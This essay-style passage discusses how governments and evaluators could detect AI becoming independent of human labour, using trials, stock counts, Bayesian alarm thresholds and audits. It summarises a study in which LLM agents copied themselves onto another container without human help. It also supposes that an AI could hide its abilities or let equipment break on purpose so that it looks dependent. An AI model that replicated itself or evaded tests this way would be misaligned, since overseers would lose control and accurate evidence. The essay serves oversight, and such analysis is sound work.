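Press reports since the early 2000s have described robots at FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, building other robots unattended for up to 30 days at a time. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a steel cylinder filled with nitrogen and sank it off Orkney, in Scotland. Nobody could touch the servers until Microsoft raised the cylinder in 2020. The company reported that the servers had failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land.

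Neither case came close to independence. FANUC's robots still needed parts from outside, and Microsoft's cylinder drew power from the grid and had no way to repair a failed server. A site that runs for a month may not be able to run for longer.

Even a month without a serious breakdown is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If breakdowns happen at random, λ times a day on average, the chance of having none in t days is e^(−λt). A factory that breaks down once every ten days on average would still have a 5 percent chance (e^(−3)) of having no breakdowns in 30 days. After such a month, an inspector could therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the factory breaks down less than once every ten days on average. If a hundred similar factories all went a month without a breakdown, the inspector could lower that limit to one breakdown per factory every 1,000 days. But a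 month's test would not reveal problems caused by slow wear, such as the failure of a new bearing that lasts eight years, however many factories were tested.

Inspectors would learn more by counting the stores before and after. Turyshev gives a balance for each essential item in a space settlement:

dS/dt = P + I − L − C,

where S is the usable stock, P is local production, I is deliveries from outside, L is losses and C is whatever growth ties up. A strict trial would set I to zero, since people make or carry most deliveries. Suppose a power plant starts the month with 400 spare pumps, needs at least 40, and ends with 370. It ran perfectly, but at that rate it will reach its minimum a year after the trial began.

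Turyshev would also require a settlement to refill its reserves while deliveries were still cut off. In one of his examples, a wastewater plant fails for ten days in every 35. It has to treat 35 days of inflow in the 25 days it works, so it needs a capacity of at least 35/25, or 1.4 times the inflow. With a capacity of 1.2 times the inflow, it could get through the first failure if its tanks were large enough, but the backlog would grow by five days' inflow every cycle, which a month-long trial would probably not reveal.

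A trial of the whole chain would be expensive, and it would be dangerous because people would have to give AI control of everything it needed to manage alone. Testing one site at a time is safer, but every site might pass because the same travelling repair crew was still working at the others. Inspectors could reduce that problem by testing several linked sites at once, such as a chip factory, its power station and the workshop that repairs its robots.

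### Strikes, lockdowns and storms

Accidental trials require nothing from the observer, but they tend to be short and incomplete. The quartz mines that Hurricane Helene closed probably reopened too soon for anyone to find out how long wafer makers could manage without them.

In July 2024 thousands of Samsung workers in South Korea began a strike that lasted more than three weeks. The company said production had not suffered, though it had a reason to play down the strike. This is some evidence that its chip factories could spare those workers for that long. But most of Samsung's employees kept working and could cover for the strikers, and a factory can usually postpone some maintenance for a few weeks.

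Lockdowns are more useful for showing which workers employers thought they could not spare. In spring 2020 New York's grid operator had 37 control-room operators and support staff live at its two control centres, so that infection would not leave the grid without them. A survey of similar arrangements at chip factories, mines and data centres could be a cheap way to start mapping the chain, as Cotra wants. It would miss jobs that become urgent only after several months.

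Ordinary absences could help too. If a factory produces just as much on days when a tenth of its technicians are ill, it can do without each absent group for a day. It might still stop if all the technicians were ill at once.

### Simulating the chain

A simulation could remove everybody at once without harming anyone. Binder's model of 402 industries could be a starting point, but it assumes that machines can do the work. For each task, a simulation of independence would need estimates of whether machines could do it, how long they would take to learn it, and how long the chain could go without it.

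Such a model would be good at finding which shortage comes first. An analyst could set the supply of one seal or lubricant to zero and see what else fails. The model would have to track short interruptions as well as yearly totals. Turyshev notes that a settlement may have minutes to deal with a pressure leak, months to replace a failed crop and years to renew its equipment, so production that covers a year's needs does not guarantee survival.

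But the model would leave out any input that nobody had entered. If the chain had 10,000 essential inputs and the modellers had listed only 9,990, the simulated chain might run forever while the real one stopped. The best use of a simulation is probably to choose the sites where a real trial would be most informative.

### Copying software

It is much easier to test whether software can copy itself. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Fudan University in Shanghai in which researchers told agents built on 32 different models to copy themselves.

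Each agent ran in a container, a walled-off software environment, on a server with eight graphics chips. It received login details for a service that would open a second container. The agent had to move its files there, install the missing software and start a copy of itself. It had no instructions for these steps, and the researchers had deliberately left some necessary programs off its list of requirements. They counted a trial as a success if the copy was running and answered a greeting. Every model had ten attempts, with a limit of two hours for the larger models and 40 minutes for the rest.

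Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded seven times out of ten. One model that succeeded three times has 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and is small enough to run on a personal computer. Models that scored higher on general tests tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.69.

Like the agent that pays its own server bills, these agents could expand only onto hardware that people had built, so their success isn't evidence that AI could make chips. The original had seven of the server's eight chips and the copy had the eighth, so one power cut would have stopped both. Pan and colleagues mainly used models whose files anyone can download, because a copy of an agent built on a proprietary model would still rely on the company's server.

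The study is more useful as a lesson in how tests can miss abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on parts of the same job and found that the models could do only a few. Pan and colleagues suspect that those tests did not bring out everything the models could do. Their agents ran on software that made the model list what was missing and plan three steps ahead. They tested different models, so the comparison is indirect, but public rankings placed theirs well below the companies' models. They say models may have had the ability as early as June 2024, months before this study measured it. An AI that fails a test of chip-factory repair might likewise pass with better tools or instructions.

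Agents have improved a lot since then, and many current ones could probably pass the Fudan test. Another success would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether AI still needs people.

### False alarms and misses

A sign is good evidence of independence only if it is much more common once AI is independent than before. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that AI is already independent at 1 percent. Suppose also that a sign, such as a chip factory passing a 90-day withdrawal trial, would appear 80 percent of the time if AI were independent and 5 percent if it were not.

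In 1,000 such situations, AI would be independent in ten, and the sign would appear in eight of those. It would also appear in about 50 of the other 990. Only eight of the 58 alarms would be real, or 14 percent. In terms of odds, the sign multiplies the starting odds by 0.80/0.05, or 16:

(1/99) × 16 ≈ 0.16, which is a probability of 14 percent.

A second, independent sign of the same quality multiplies the odds by 16 again.

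| Evidence | Chance that AI is independent |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% |
| The analyst looked for one sign and did not find it | 0.2% |
| One sign | 14% |
| Two correlated signs | 23% |
| Two independent signs | 72% |

Signs are correlated when they share a cause. A company that moved its technicians to a remote control room might report both fewer staff on site and longer periods without a visit, even though it still needed as many people. The table assumes that the second sign appears 50 percent of the time when the first is a false alarm and 90 percent of the time when the first is genuine. Two such signs are much weaker evidence than two independent ones. Many of the available signs would probably be correlated because they come from the same few companies.

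An analyst who checked one such sign every month would expect about three false alarms in five years. AFOAT-1 had 111 false alarms before it detected the Soviet bomb, but it could tolerate them because its chemists had a second, much better test.

In 1949 radiochemical evidence was nearly enough on its own to establish that a bomb had exploded. Suppose debris like that on the filters had a 95 percent chance of appearing if there had been a bomb, and a 1 in 10,000 chance otherwise. A single analysis would then raise the probability of a bomb from 1 percent to 99 percent. These figures are invented, but the chemists had good reason to be confident because they could compare the debris with material of known origin. When Tracerlab lacked a sample for one comparison, Los Alamos irradiated one over a weekend and delivered it on Monday, according to Northrup and Rock. Later, a chemist in California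 examined plutonium from rainwater on Kodiak and found isotopes that suggested an explosion rather than a reactor accident.

Analysts can measure the 5 percent false-alarm rate now, because AI still depends on people and any sign of independence today is a false alarm. They could start collecting those false alarms immediately, as AFOAT-1 did with its routine flights. But nobody can quickly build a small independent AI economy for comparison, so the 80 percent detection rate has to remain a guess until AI has become independent at least once.

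That guess could be much too high if an AI hid what it could do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes. If concealment cut the chance of seeing the sign from 80 to 10 percent, failing to find it would lower the probability of independence only from 1 percent to 0.95 percent.

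### When to act

How much evidence a government needs depends on what it plans to do. Let C be the cost of acting when there was no need, and L the net benefit of acting when there was. Acting is worthwhile on average if the probability p of independence satisfies

p > C / (C + L).

If a needless inspection does 1 unit of harm and a needed one does 19 units of good, an inspection is worth ordering when the chance that it is needed exceeds 5 percent. If halting the construction of robot factories does 50 units of harm when needless and 50 units of good when needed, the threshold is 50 percent. A single sign, which puts the chance at 14 percent, would justify the inspection, and two independent signs would justify the halt.

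But a halt might come too late if AI had already become independent. This is the argument for an earlier marker, as fissile material is for a bomb, and the best candidate is the number of people AI still needs. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra said it mattered a great deal for threat modelling whether that number was a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000.

The right level for an alarm depends on how fast the number is falling. Suppose governments want their response in place before it reaches N*, they need R years to respond, and the number halves every h years. They should raise the alarm at

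N_alarm = N* × 2^(R/h).

With N* at 10,000 people and R at five years (one to finish the count and four to act), the alarm should go off at 320,000 people if the number halves every year, and at about ten million if it halves every six months. Cotra guesses that the number is in the tens of millions today, so with six-month halving the alarm would be due within a year or two.

One possible schedule would start with cheap measures:

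| People still needed | Response |
|---|---|
| 10 million | Yearly counts, with repair logs open to inspectors |
| 1 million | Unannounced withdrawal trials at linked sites |
| 100,000 | Official approval before machines take over the jobs hardest to replace |
| 10,000 | No new robot or chip factories without an agreement on how people would keep control |

If Lee is right, AI may need millions of people for decades. An alarm set to go off at ten million people could then stay on for most of a working lifetime. Yearly counts would do little harm over that period, but a ban on automation would keep people in dangerous jobs and make electricity and chips more expensive. Officials who had been through that might also ignore the next alarm.

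A total would miss the case of the five seal makers, in which endurance changes only when machines replace the last few people. Governments would need a separate alarm for endurance, which might go off if the chain could run without help for more than, say, three years.

Companies would have reasons to manipulate whatever number set off the alarm. If the alarm went off when an AI company and its suppliers employed fewer than 100,000 people, they could keep 100,000 on the payroll even after machines could do their jobs. A company's own figures can be poor evidence even without intent to mislead. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer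 as a no. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, but asked for indicators that would give earlier notice.

Unannounced trials would make it harder to pad the payroll with unneeded staff, because inspectors would see what happened when those staff stayed at home. The trials would be less effective against an AI trying to look dependent, since it could deliberately let something break while the staff were away.

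Anthropic's early warning threshold for the automation of research shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published this on 5 November, nearly four months later, after seeing extensive private data. By comparison, Truman announced the Soviet bomb 25 days after it exploded in 1949.

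### Who would look

The Air Force's interim detection network had a staff of about 1,300, including support, according to Northrup and Rock. Nobody watches the AI production chain on that scale. Evaluators such as METR have the best access to AI companies of any outsiders, but they mostly study models.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed for METR the danger that Anthropic's models would act against their developers' intentions, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. A finding of low risk is reassuring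 only if the same methods would have detected a high risk had there been one.

METR's access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. But the public still sees much less than the evaluators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

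Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits before there is anything well defined to audit. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could prove false, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI would try to escape human control. Some claims about dependence on people are easier to audit. An inspector with a camera at the gate can check whether a plant ran for 90 days with nobody inside. Judging whether it could do so for 20 years would still require extrapolation.

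The European Commission has legal powers that METR lacks. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to test whether a model can copy itself or plan the maintenance of a chip factory. The powers do not cover counting the technicians in a factory, and most of the relevant factories are outside the EU.

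METR's reviews of Anthropic do not cover factories or robots either. The closest they come is automated research, which could include designing chips or robots but not making them. Labour inspectors and statistical offices have access to mines, factories and payrolls, but they count jobs and accidents, and none appears to record which jobs the AI production chain could not run without.
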